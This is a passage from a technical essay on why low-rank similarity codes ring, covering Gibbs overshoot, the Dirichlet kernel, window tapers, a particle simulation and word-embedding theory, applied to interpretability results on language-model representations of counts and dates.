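With any finite number of terms, the sum rises above 1 just after the jump and then oscillates around 1. The table gives the overshoot as a percentage of the jump's height, which is 2.

| Terms | Position of the peak | Height of the peak | Overshoot |
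|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 1.273 | 13.7% |
| 2 | 45° | 1.200 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 18° | 1.182 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 9° | 1.180 | 9.0% |
| limit | approaches 0° | 1.179 | 8.9% |

Adding terms moves the overshoot closer to the jump but does not remove it. At any fixed angle away from the jump, the sum eventually converges to the correct value, though the error can grow before it shrinks. At 18°, three terms give 0.99, which is nearly exact, but five give 1.18.

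Harris (1978) points out in *On the Use of Windows for Harmonic Analysis* that a truncated Fourier series has the smallest mean squared error, but approximations that minimize this error tend to oscillate around their target. The low-rank matrix given by Eckart and Young's theorem also minimizes squared error, so it can ring for the same reason.

### The Dirichlet kernel

Suppose the code keeps the constant mode and all waves with up to *m* cycles, which makes 2*m* + 1 modes. If they all have equal weight, their sum is the Dirichlet kernel:

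*D*ₘ(θ) = 1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ + … + 2 cos *m*θ

To simplify it, multiply both sides by sin(θ/2) and use the identity

2 sin(θ/2) cos *k*θ = sin((*k* + ½)θ) − sin((*k* − ½)θ)

Each term then cancels part of the next, and only the last sine remains:

*D*ₘ(θ) = sin((*m* + ½)θ) / sin(θ/2)

The kernel has a peak of height 2*m* + 1 at zero and first crosses zero at 360°/(2*m* + 1). In the rank-5 example, *m* = 2, so the peak is 5 and the first zero is at 72°. The first trough is −0.25 times the peak height for five modes, −0.233 for seven and −0.222 for thirteen. As the number of modes grows, this ratio approaches −0.217, the lowest value of sin *x*/*x*.

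The Dirichlet kernel also describes what truncation does to any other similarity curve on a circle. Let *f*(*s*) be the ideal similarity at distance *s*, with *n* values around the circle. The eigenvalue of the waves with *k* cycles is λₖ = Σ *f*(*s*) cos(2π*ks*/*n*), summed over all *s*. Because *f* is the same in both directions, the sines cancel, and

Σ *f*(*s*) cos(2π*k*(*d* − *s*)/*n*) = λₖ cos(2π*kd*/*n*)

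Adding this up over the kept waves gives the truncated similarity at distance *d*:

*g*(*d*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*s*) *D*ₘ(2π(*d* − *s*)/*n*)

This operation is a convolution with the Dirichlet kernel. It replaces each similarity with a weighted sum of the similarities around it. Some of the weights are negative, so *g* can be negative even if *f* is not.

A convolution also explains why the square wave's overshoot doesn't shrink. When the kernel is centred just far enough to the right of the jump, its main peak lies entirely on the high side, where the wave is 1, and only sidelobes reach the low side, where it is −1. Those sidelobes have a combined weight of about −0.09, which leaves about 1.09 for the high side, so the convolution gives 1.09 × 1 + (−0.09) × (−1), or about 1.18. With more terms, the kernel's lobes become narrower and taller, but the area of each lobe tends to a constant, so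 the overshoot does too.

### Spectral leakage

The same mathematics explains what engineers call spectral leakage, in which a pure tone in a recording of limited length can appear at many frequencies instead of one. A recording of *N* samples is compared with waves that complete a whole number of cycles in *N* samples, and a tone whose frequency falls between two of these has a component along every one of them. If the tone lies exactly halfway between two measured frequencies in a long recording, each of those two shows 64 per cent of its amplitude. The next frequency on either side shows 21 per cent, and the one after that 13 per cent.

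*Windows, Harmonic Analysis, and the Discrete Fourier Transform* (Harris, 1976) traces the leakage to the ends of the recording. The analysis treats the recording as one period of an endlessly repeating signal. If the tone doesn't complete whole cycles, the end of one copy doesn't join smoothly to the start of the next, and this mismatch causes leakage at all frequencies.

Leakage occurs because a recording is cut off in time, which produces sidelobes across frequencies. A low-rank code cuts off frequencies instead, so its sidelobes appear across distances. Its 2*m* + 1 modes correspond to the recording's *N* samples. Harris puts the highest sidelobe of an unmodified recording about 13 decibels below the peak, a ratio of 0.22, which agrees with the ratio for the code.

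### Which case fits a similarity matrix?

A strict Gibbs overshoot requires a similarity curve with a jump, such as a flat band that drops abruptly to zero at its edge. The curve cannot jump if neighbouring values have similar vectors. If two neighbours have unit vectors with cosine *c*, the distance between those vectors is √(2 − 2*c*), and their similarities to any third unit vector differ by at most that distance. With *c* = 0.98, no similarity can change by more than 0.2 from one value to the next. If the scale is made finer and the cosine between neighbours approaches 1, this bound shrinks to zero.

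The exception is a code in which even neighbours are nearly unrelated, such as the flat band of height 0.18 that is barely possible for 150 values. The band's edge is a real jump, but such a code would represent a count poorly.

With a narrow, tapered band, by contrast, the trough fades as the code keeps more modes. When the code keeps only a few modes, the Dirichlet kernel is much wider than the band, so the band acts almost like a single spike and the truncated curve is nearly a copy of the kernel. This is why the triangular band that reaches zero at ten steps has a trough of −0.24 at rank 5, close to the kernel's −0.25. With more modes, the kernel becomes narrower than the band, so its positive and negative lobes fall on similar values of the ideal curve and largely cancel.

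Similarity matrices with a narrow band therefore show Dirichlet sidelobes rather than a Gibbs overshoot. The theoretical value to compare with a measured trough is the height of one sidelobe, which is 22 to 25 per cent of the peak for codes with five or more modes. The 9 per cent Gibbs figure is a share of a jump and comes from the combined area of many sidelobes.

The closest counterpart to the square wave would be a band so narrow that each value resembles only itself. Its trough would stay near −0.21 even if the code kept the slowest 75 of 150 modes. But the eigenvalues of that matrix are all equal, so the squared error would be the same if the code kept fast waves instead of slow ones. Similarity between neighbours puts the slow waves first and makes the sidelobes eventually fade as more modes are kept.

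### Turning the fast waves down

The sidelobes of the Dirichlet kernel come from giving every kept wave full weight and every other wave none. According to Harris, Lipót Fejér noticed that truncated Fourier series oscillate, and that the oscillations contract as the number of terms grows. He therefore averaged the sums of different lengths, since one sum is often too high where another is too low. A slow wave appears in most of the sums and a fast one in few, so averaging gives the waves weights that decline linearly with frequency.

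Signal engineers call such a set of weights a window. They apply it to the samples of a recording, often because the sidelobes of a strong tone can hide a weak one nearby. For a low-rank code, the weights multiply the eigenvalues. If *m* is again the number of cycles in the fastest kept wave and *x* = *k*/(*m* + 1), the common choices for the wave with *k* cycles are:

| Name | Weight | Largest sidelobe | Width at half height | Distance to first zero |
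|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut | 1 | −0.217 | 1 | 1 |
| Lanczos | sin(π*x*)/(π*x*) | −0.048 | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Fejér | 1 − *x* | 0.047 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Hamming | 0.54 + 0.46 cos π*x* | 0.007 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Hann | 0.5 + 0.5 cos π*x* | −0.027 | 1.66 | 2 |

The sidelobes are given as fractions of the peak, and the widths as multiples of the width for a sharp cut. All the figures are limits for a code with many modes. They follow directly from the weights, so they don't rely on Harris's plots, some of which are incorrect according to *Some Windows with Very Good Sidelobe Behavior; Application to Discrete Hilbert Transform*.

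Every taper in the table widens the peak, but some suppress the sidelobes more for a given amount of widening. Harris explains the Hann weights as a sum of three Dirichlet kernels. A half-size copy sits on each side of the central kernel, near its first zeros, and the copies' sidelobes mostly cancel the central ones because they have the opposite sign. The Hamming weights change the proportions so that the first sidelobe cancels almost completely. Fejér's weights do worse than both because they square a Dirichlet kernel, which turns each of its zeros into a double zero. Harris calls this wasteful because the extra zeros could have reduced the sidelobes in between.

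### Fejér weights at rank 5

With five modes, Fejér's weights are 1 for the constant, 2/3 for the waves with one cycle and 1/3 for those with two. For an extremely narrow band, whose leading eigenvalues are almost equal, the similarity is proportional to

1 + (4/3) cos θ + (2/3) cos 2θ = (2 cos θ + 1)²/3

The right side follows from cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1. A square is never negative, so the negative trough is gone. The curve peaks at 3 when θ = 0, falls to zero at 120° and rises to 1/3 at 180°, which is 0.11 of the peak. With a sharp cut, the similarity reached zero at 72°.

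Building this code only requires shrinking the coordinates for the faster waves. Multiplying each coordinate by the square root of its weight makes the one-cycle coordinates 0.82 times as large and the two-cycle coordinates 0.58 times as large. The code still has five dimensions.

The next table compares the tapers for five modes with equal eigenvalues, with distances in steps for 150 values.

| Name | Weights | Half of peak | First zero | Trough | At 75 steps |
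|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut | 1, 1, 1 | 18 steps | 30 steps | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Lanczos | 1, 0.83, 0.41 | 22 steps | 40 steps | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Fejér | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 23 steps | 50 steps | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hamming | 1, 0.77, 0.31 | 24 steps | 46 steps | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Hann | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 25 steps | 50 steps | −0.02 | 0 |

None of these removes both the trough and the rebound without widening the peak. Antenna designers faced the same trade-off and developed the Dolph–Chebyshev weights, which Harris describes as giving the narrowest peak for a given sidelobe level. At rank 5, these weights are 1, 0.83 and 0.52. They limit the trough and the rebound to a tenth of the peak, and the similarity first reaches zero after 37 steps.

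Fejér's weights remove negative similarities from any matrix on a circle whose ideal similarities are all nonnegative, even when the band is not extremely narrow. This is because each new similarity is a weighted sum of the ideal ones, with no negative weights. The fourth step of the low-rank argument therefore needs another condition, since low rank produces negative sidelobes when combined with a sharp cut, but low rank alone does not force them. A few slow waves can never produce a narrow peak with flat zero on both sides, but they can produce a wider peak with no trough.

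### What a taper costs

The loss of resolution depends on how far apart the values are. If all vectors have the same length, neighbouring values are 3.4 degrees apart in the sharply cut rank-5 code and 2.8 degrees apart under Fejér's weights. Telling 42 from 43 as reliably under Fejér's weights would therefore require about 18 per cent less noise. The loss is larger for distant values, since similarity first reaches zero at 50 steps instead of 30.

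Any rank-5 code of this kind without negative similarities must have an average cosine of at least 1/3, whatever its weights. At three positions spaced evenly around the circle, including the peak, the waves with one and two cycles each sum to zero, so the similarities there have the same average as those around the whole circle. If none of them is negative, the peak can be at most three times that average, and the peak cosine is 1. Fejér's weights reach this minimum exactly. The sharply cut code has a lower average of 1/5 because some of its similarities are negative.

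The sharp cut is always at least as good by squared error. For the triangular band that ends at ten steps, the total squared error at rank 5 is 533 with the sharp cut and about 600 with Fejér's weights, even when the overall scale is adjusted to suit those weights. The 13 per cent increase is small enough that a fairly modest preference for avoiding negative similarities could outweigh it.

A taper can also arise without any such preference. Suppose training penalised long vectors by adding 2μ times their total squared length to the squared error. The best code would then subtract μ from every eigenvalue and drop any mode whose eigenvalue was below μ. The weights would fall towards zero at the cut instead of stopping abruptly. For the same triangular band, a penalty just large enough to leave five modes makes the trough half as deep, −0.12 instead of −0.24, and moves the first zero from 30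 steps to 36. Language models do not minimise this sum, but the example shows that limiting vector length affects ringing differently from limiting dimensions.

### Signs of a taper in a real code

The cosines that Gurnee and colleagues plotted for Haiku turn negative and then positive again. A Fejér code for a narrow band on a circle would not produce this pattern, whether or not the researchers centred the vectors. Before centring, it would have no negative cosines. Centring would lower the whole curve, so that the rank-5 cosines fell to −0.50 and recovered only to −0.33. This is evidence against a strong taper of that kind in Haiku, though Haiku's counts lie on a line with a widening band, not on a circle.

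Haiku's code may still have a milder taper, particularly in its earliest layers, where the peak is wider and the ringing weaker. But a taper is hard to distinguish from a broad similarity target. For example, a triangular band that reaches zero at 42 steps has leading eigenvalues in the ratio 1 to 0.77 to 0.31, which matches the Hamming weights to two decimal places. Cutting this broad band off sharply at rank 5 therefore gives the same code, up to scale, as reducing the higher frequencies of a very narrow one with a Hamming taper.

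## Does ringing appear when nothing is explicitly truncated?

Training never explicitly truncates a matrix, so the low-rank argument is more convincing if ringing also appears in systems that settle into a few dimensions by themselves. Two candidates are a simulation of particles on a sphere and a small network that Chris Olah and Josh Batson of Anthropic trained in 2023. Ringing does appear in the particle simulation, although the forces between the particles directly favour negative similarity.

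### Particles on a sphere

Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 particles on a sphere of radius 1 in six dimensions. The particles have a fixed order that wraps around, so the last is next to the first. Each particle attracts its six nearest neighbours in this order on either side and repels all the others. The researchers chose six neighbours to match the typical error of their probes, about five characters.

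Let *r* be the distance between two particles, *d* the number of steps between them in the order, and *w* the width of the attractive zone. The forces act along the line between the particles, with these strengths:

- for *d* ≤ *w*, an attraction of (1 − (*d* − 1)/2) / *r*
- for *d* > *w*, a repulsion of min(5, 1/*r*) / *r*

For particles more than 0.2 apart, the repulsion is 1/*r*², as between electric charges. At shorter distances it is 5/*r*, which grows more slowly as the particles approach. The simulation adds up the forces on each particle, subtracts some friction and moves the particle a small step. It then divides the particle's position vector by its length to put the particle back on the sphere.

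The printed formula probably differs from the one in the simulation. With *w* = 6, the printed formula gives an attraction of 1/*r* for the nearest neighbour, half that for the second and zero for the third. The attraction is negative for the fourth to sixth, so a particle would repel those neighbours. The description in words, with six attracting neighbours on each side, is likely to describe the simulation more accurately.

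Once the particles settle, the heat map of their inner products shows two rings, and the curve through the particles has ripples when projected into three dimensions. No modes were removed; the ringing comes from the forces between the particles and the limited number of dimensions.

In the low-rank argument, distant values should have a similarity of zero, but repulsion keeps pushing two particles apart even when they are already at 90 degrees. If all 100 particles repelled one another and had at least 99 dimensions, every pair would settle at a cosine of −1/99. Repulsion also tends to move the average position towards the centre of the sphere, which has the same effect as centring the data. Repulsion itself therefore produces part of the troughs. The rebounds are better evidence of ringing, because repulsion works against them and they appear only when the particles cannot all stay far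 from one another.

### The seam of a baseball

In three dimensions, the particles settle on a curve like the seam of a baseball. One family of such curves is

*x* = *a* cos *t* + *b* cos 3*t*, *y* = *a* sin *t* − *b* sin 3*t*, *z* = 2√(*ab*) sin 2*t*

where *a* + *b* = 1 and *t* runs from 0° to 360°. The squares of the three coordinates add up to (*a* + *b*)², so the whole curve lies on the unit sphere. With *b* = 0, it is a great circle of length 6.3. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3, it rises and falls twice on its way round and is 10.8 units long.

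Truncating a narrow band to rank 3 gives a different result. It keeps the constant mode and the one-cycle waves, which place the values on a flat circle with no ripples. The seam has no constant part, but it includes one of the two-cycle waves and some of both three-cycle waves, all of which the truncation would have dropped. The particles' code is therefore not just the truncated code reached by another method.

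The two codes also differ in whether a linear map can slide the curve along itself. This is possible for the truncated code on a circle and for Haiku's count curve, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that it generally isn't for the curves in their simulation. In three dimensions, a linear map can move every point of a smooth closed curve on a sphere steadily along that curve only if the curve is a circle, so no linear map can do this for the seam.

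The forces alone do not always produce the seam. Depending on where they start, the particles can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small movement makes the arrangement worse although a better one exists elsewhere. Widening the attractive zone and then narrowing it again usually frees them. This is harder in three dimensions, because a typical curve on an ordinary sphere crosses itself and the strands block each other. Gurnee and colleagues suggest widening the zone until the particles form a great circle before narrowing it, or starting in four dimensions and then switching to three.

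### The toy model of 2023

Olah and Batson described their experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. They wanted to know why networks often represent a continuous quantity with many separate units. An image network could represent the orientation of a curved line with one neuron for the angle, or with two for its sine and cosine. InceptionV1 instead has about ten curve detectors.

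They built on a small network from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has to store many features in fewer dimensions. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, use the same design. The network turns an input *x*, with one entry per feature, into an output

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* compresses the *n* features into *k* dimensions, *W*ᵀ expands them again, *b* is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x*′ and *x*. Each column of *W* is the vector for one feature, so the entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are the inner products of these vectors.

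In the original experiments, the features were independent. Olah and Batson placed them evenly around a circle and activated neighbouring features together. For each training example, they picked a random angle θ and a random strength *m*, then gave the feature at angle φ the value

*m* cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ πℓ/2, and 0 otherwise

Each example is thus a smooth bump centred on θ, and the length scale ℓ sets its width. When ℓ is small, the network has to locate the angle precisely.

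Gurnee and colleagues cite these notes as the source of Olah's prediction of ripples. Olah and Batson emphasised a different result. As they varied ℓ, they found that the network could divide the circle into discrete units instead of representing it as a continuous curve, which they called "emergent discretization". They described the results as extremely preliminary and suspected that the discretization at the smallest length scale might be a failure of the optimisation.

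Discretization complicates the low-rank argument. If neighbouring features merge into groups, their similarity depends on group membership as well as distance, so the similarity matrix is no longer circulant. Training can therefore produce an asymmetric code even though the task treats every angle alike.

### The same network without its ReLU

Removing the ReLU and the offsets makes the problem solvable by hand. The output becomes *x*′ = *W*ᵀ*Wx*, and the average squared error is smallest when *W*ᵀ*W* projects the data onto its *k* leading principal components, computed without centring. The examples are copies of one bump at random angles, so those components are waves.

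A projection leaves the waves it keeps unchanged and removes the rest, so every kept wave has the same weight in *W*ᵀ*W*. The similarities between the feature vectors therefore follow the Dirichlet kernel exactly. In five dimensions, the trough is −0.25 whether the bump is narrow or extends a quarter of the way round the circle on each side.

This differs from fitting a similarity matrix directly, where widening the band makes the trough shallower because the slower waves gain weight. In the linear network, a wider bump changes the data in a similar way, but the waves keep equal weights in the code. Both criteria minimise squared error, but they can predict very different amounts of ringing.

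When the ReLU is restored, a feature that should be off produces no error if its value before the ReLU is negative, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A positive value causes an error unless the offset cancels it, and an offset large enough to do so also weakens the outputs that should be on. Troughs can therefore be harmless in places where rebounds would cause errors. This suggests that the trained network should have deeper troughs and weaker rebounds than the linear one, but the calculation for the linear network is not enough to confirm it.

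### Optimal by which measure?

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal in two senses. They describe the ringing as "optimal with respect to a simple physical model", meaning the particles, and they argue that rippled curves make the best trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable. Several criteria are in play, and only two come with a proof:

| Criterion | What it rewards | Proof that a ringing code is best? |
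|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the similarity matrix | matching a chosen ideal matrix at a given rank | yes, if the ideal band is narrow |
| Squared error of the linear network | recovering the features from *k* numbers | yes |
| Forces in the simulation | closeness to neighbours, distance from the rest | no |
| Squared error of the network with a ReLU | recovering the features, with negative outputs set to zero | no |
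| Training loss of a language model | predicting the next token | no |

The first proof is Eckart and Young's theorem, which applies only after someone has chosen the ideal matrix and the rank, and has decided to measure error by squared error. The Fejér weights discussed earlier give a code of the same rank with no negative similarities and only modestly higher squared error.

For the simulation, "optimal" can mean only that the particles have reached a local minimum of their energy, because the formula as printed has no global minimum. An attraction of 1/*r* corresponds to an energy of ln *r*, which falls without limit as *r* approaches zero, so two neighbouring particles could keep lowering the total energy by moving closer together. If the simulation uses a different formula, a global minimum may exist, but the heat map does not show that the particles reached it.

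The trade-off with distinguishability depends on which values the model has to distinguish. In six dimensions, there are 160 vectors with three coordinates equal to ±1/√3 and three equal to zero, because there are 20 ways to place the zeros and eight ways to choose the signs. The cosine between any two of these vectors is at most 2/3, so they are at least 48 degrees apart. A model could assign 150 of them to the counts 1 to 150 in any order. Neighbouring counts would then be far easier to tell apart than in the sharply cut rank-5 code, where they are 3.4 degrees apart.

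Such a code would be a poor choice for line-breaking. Like a code with a separate direction for each count, it would not tolerate noise in the estimate, and in general no linear map could shift the counts along. But both objections concern how useful it is to give similar counts similar vectors. A rippled curve can be the best compromise only if that similarity is useful, and whether it is the best then depends on how useful the similarity is compared with telling counts apart.

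The relevant measure for a language model is its training loss. The experiments on Haiku show that the model uses its six-dimensional code, but they do not compare it with other codes of the same size. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models to use different six-dimensional codes, some with ringing and some with tapered waves, and compare how well they predict line breaks.

### Do more dimensions mean more ringing?

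Gurnee and colleagues report that raising the number of dimensions in the simulation increases the curvature and the amount of ringing. Yet the sidelobes of a fixed band shrink when it keeps more of its modes. The apparent conflict largely disappears if "amount" means the number of rings rather than their height.

To compare the two cases, take 100 values on a circle and a triangular band that reaches zero at seven steps, just beyond the sixth neighbour. Truncation then gives:

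| Modes kept | Sidelobes on each side | First trough | First rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.33 | none |
| 5 | 2 | −0.23 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 4 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

Each added pair of modes creates another sidelobe (counting the one at the opposite point of the circle) and makes the first trough shallower. The first rebound appears at five modes and shrinks as more are added. Going from three modes to five therefore increases the ringing, whether measured by the number of sidelobes or by the height of the first rebound. By 25 modes, the sidelobes have almost disappeared.

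The simulation allows only three to eight dimensions, far fewer than 25. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how high the rings are for each number of dimensions, so their statement is compatible with rings that become lower as they become more numerous. Measuring the heights in the simulation would show whether they fall as they do under truncation.

With enough dimensions, the particles' rings should fade too. The inner products of all pairs, counting each particle with itself, add up to the squared length of the sum of the position vectors. This total cannot be negative, which limits how far repulsion can lower the average distant similarity. The repulsion energy rises more and more steeply as two particles become more similar, so for a given average it is lowest when all the distant similarities are equal and there are no rings. A sphere with about as many dimensions as particles allows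 such arrangements. One example is the centred triangular band, whose similarities are all equal outside the band.

At a fixed dimension, narrowing the band or the attractive zone strengthens the ringing, but the results eventually differ. A rank-5 code of slow waves never contains more than two cycles, however narrow the band, so its curve approaches a fixed shape with at most two sidelobes on each side. Gurnee and colleagues report that the simulated curve bends more as the number of particles grows and the zone becomes relatively narrower. In the limit, it approaches a space-filling curve, which passes through every part of the sphere. This requires ever faster waves and more rings, but no extra dimensions.

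Counting the cycles in a real model's principal components could distinguish these cases. If the six leading components of a character count contain only the slowest waves, up to about three cycles over the range, the code resembles a truncated matrix. Much faster waves among the six would suggest that the curve folds to fit the available space, as the particles do.

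## Could the statistics of text produce the rippled curves?

For words such as months and years, the statistics of text can produce rippled curves without any truncation. The clearest evidence comes from word-embedding models, which are much simpler than transformers and learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues developed the theory in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (ICML 2026). In their account, the similarity between two years falls steadily with the time between them, without ringing, but the components of the code are still waves. Character counts are harder to explain this way, because a count is not a word and the model has to compute it.

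### How word vectors acquire the largest modes

Word2vec, the best-known word-embedding model, processes text through a window a few words wide. Training raises the inner product of two words' vectors when the words share a window, and lowers it for words drawn at random. If *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of two words and *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that they appear together, then *P*ᵢⱼ equals *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ for unrelated words.

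Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what such a model learns when it has fewer dimensions than words. They approximated the word2vec loss by the first terms of its Taylor series and chose weights that keep frequent words from dominating. Up to a scale and a constant, the loss then equals the total squared difference between the inner products and the entries of a matrix *M*:

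*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / (½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

An entry of *M* is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that appear together three times as often as they would by chance, and −2 for words that never appear together. By Eckart and Young's theorem, the best vectors in *d* dimensions keep the *d* modes of *M* with the largest eigenvalues, as long as those eigenvalues are positive.

If the vectors start out very small, the model learns the modes one at a time, largest first, until it has used all its dimensions. A mode with eigenvalue λ and starting variance *s*² appears after a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/*s*²), so a mode with half the eigenvalue takes almost twice as long. For these models, the third step of the low-rank argument is therefore a mathematical result about training.

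The result depends on the approximation and the chosen weights. With arbitrary weights, even finding the best low-rank solution is computationally hard. But when Karkada, Simon and colleagues trained the simplified models on Wikipedia, the vectors closely resembled those from word2vec.

### When co-occurrence depends only on distance

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues add the assumption that how often two dates appear together in text, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. This makes the part of *M* covering the twelve months circulant and the part covering a range of years Toeplitz. They also assume that *M* has no negative eigenvalues and that the model has enough dimensions for every mode, so the inner products of the word vectors equal the entries of *M*.

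For the months, the result for circulant matrices gives the code directly, whatever the kernel. In Wikipedia, the kernel for both months and years is close to an exponential:

*C*(*x*) = exp(−|*x*|/σ)

Here *x* is the distance between two dates on a scale where the whole range runs from −1 to 1, and σ is the distance over which similarity falls to 37 per cent. For months, the kernel also includes the longer ways round the year, because a mention of January near April may refer to the January before or the one after. The wave with *n* cycles then has *k* = π*n*, and up to an overall scale its amplitude (the square root of its eigenvalue) is

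*a* = √(2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²))

Years have a first and a last value, so the circulant result does not apply. The exponential has a special property that solves the problem anyway. Taking its second derivative gives back the same exponential, apart from a spike at zero where the curve has a corner:

(1 − σ² d²/d*x*²) exp(−|*x*|/σ) = 2σ δ(*x*)

where δ is a spike with area 1. Now suppose that φ is a mode with eigenvalue λ, so that averaging φ with exponential weights gives λφ. Applying the operation in brackets to both sides undoes the averaging and leaves 2σφ = λ(φ − σ²φ″). This rearranges to φ″ = −*k*²φ, with λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²*k*²). The solutions are sines and cosines, and the amplitude formula is the same as on the circle.

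The ends of the range affect only the frequencies. At the right-hand end, all the other values lie to the left, so the slope of the mode there must be −1/σ times its height. For a sine, this requires tan *k* = −σ*k*. Centring turns the cosine modes into cos *kx* minus its average, with tan *k* = *k*/(1 + σ(1 + σ)*k*²). The number of cycles the *n*th component completes over the range is between *n*/2 and (*n* + 1)/2, and is usually not a whole or half number.

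As an example, let σ be 0.25. For the years 1700 to 2020, similarity then falls to 37 per cent after 40 years. The formulas give:

| Component | Cycles over the range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.19 | 17% |
| 3 | 1.70 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.64 | 6% |
| 6 | 3.10 | 5% |

These are exact waves only in the limit of many closely spaced values, but 321 years come close to it.

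### A steady decline and a rippled picture

In this example, the similarity between two years is 0.37 at a distance of 40 years, 0.14 at 80 and 0.05 at 120. It never turns negative or rises with distance. The code has lost no modes, but the curve in a plot of its first three components still bends back and forth, as it does for an untruncated narrow band.

A rippled picture is therefore not evidence of truncation. The bent curves that Modell and colleagues found for dates and years, and the helix in the first three components of Haiku's character count, could each come from a full-rank code in which similarity falls smoothly with distance.

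The cosines are more informative. Centring the exponential code, like centring a narrow band, makes distant similarities negative but cannot produce the second positive stripe in Haiku's heat maps. That stripe must have another cause, such as truncation or a similarity target that itself oscillates.

### Months and years in real models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues tested the theory on word vectors built from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They also examined Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight language model from Google, using prompts such as "In the year 1776". In both, the months form a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 form an open loop, as the theory predicts.

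The theory also predicts that plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure traced by two waves of different frequencies. The word vectors for years follow the predicted curves, with small kinks around the two world wars. The kinks appear because so many articles discuss those years that co-occurrence no longer depends only on distance in time. When the researchers treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 calendar dates traced Lissajous curves too.

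Because the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, the first two components show a circle or an open loop, and the ripples become visible only in the third. The months, for example, lie on a saddle shaped like a Pringles crisp.

Some details of the data do not fit the assumptions:

- The word "may" has other meanings, which distort the vector for the month. The researchers left May out when they computed the components of the word vectors. Gemma can tell from the prompt that May is a month, and places it on the circle.
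- Gemma reads years digit by digit, so it represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 similarly. Its heat map has bright stripes away from the diagonal that have nothing to do with ringing.
- Nearly half the eigenvalues of *M* for Wikipedia are negative. Models that learn separate vectors for a word and for its role as context can use these modes, but the inner products between word vectors then depend on the eigenvalues' sizes without their signs. The theory therefore usually gets the overall scale of the components wrong, although it predicts their frequencies and relative amplitudes well.

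The same theory explains why a linear probe can recover a date from a curved code. With a limited number of components, the best linear read-out is a truncated Fourier series of the date. On a circle with many values, three pairs of waves leave 17 per cent of the date's variance unexplained, and ten pairs leave 6 per cent. On the circle, the date jumps from its highest value back to its lowest, so the read-out has a true Gibbs overshoot at the jump even if the similarities do not ring.

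### What a limited number of dimensions adds

Real word-embedding models never have room for every mode of *M*. Truncation can therefore add ringing to a curve that would have been rippled anyway. To see how much, take 150 values on a circle with an exponential kernel and keep only the constant mode and the two slowest pairs of waves:

| Steps for similarity to fall to 37% | All modes, at 75 steps | Five modes, lowest point | Five modes, at 75 steps |
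|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.21 at 44 steps | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.12 at 46 steps | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 at 52 steps | 0.13 |

Similarity falls all the way to the opposite side of the circle when all modes are kept. With only five, it always starts rising again before that point, because the second pair of waves has an eigenvalue more than a quarter of the first pair's for any σ. The five-mode similarity becomes negative only if the full exponential similarity falls to 37 per cent of its peak within about 17 steps.

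In a real model, the limit on dimensions applies to the whole vocabulary. A wave over the years is kept only if its eigenvalue is large enough relative to those of the modes for all other topics, so the number of dimensions in the model does not directly give the number of waves in the code for years.

This competition can also preserve the code when the months' own co-occurrence statistics are removed. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues set all 144 month-with-month entries of the matrix *M* to zero, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the original entries. If the inner products had to match every entry of the changed matrix, the months would have been unrelated to one another.

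The information comes from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which shows the opposite pattern. In the researchers' model of this effect, each word is most common at some time of year, and the eigenvalues of the seasonal modes grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The number of removed entries is fixed, so removing them matters less as the vocabulary grows. A low-rank code keeps the large seasonal modes and can use them to fill in the missing similarities.

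Two more experiments support this explanation. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. As more helper words were added, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number, and faster for seasonal words than for random ones.

In the low-rank argument, limiting the number of dimensions distorts ideal similarities, but here it makes the similarities more accurate because the truncated code ignores a local gap in the data.

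### From months to chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as shifts around a circle or rotations of a sphere. If a group's operations leave the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, the group determines the possible modes, and the text determines their sizes. For shifts around a circle, the modes are the familiar sines and cosines.

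They first repeated the test on months, with a smaller sample of Wikipedia. Consecutive months were on average about 31 degrees apart in the first plane and 66 in the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60.

The second test used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. The operations are transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. A version of *M* that exactly obeys these symmetries accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the real *M*. The average cosine between the predicted and learned positions in the leading plane was 0.98.

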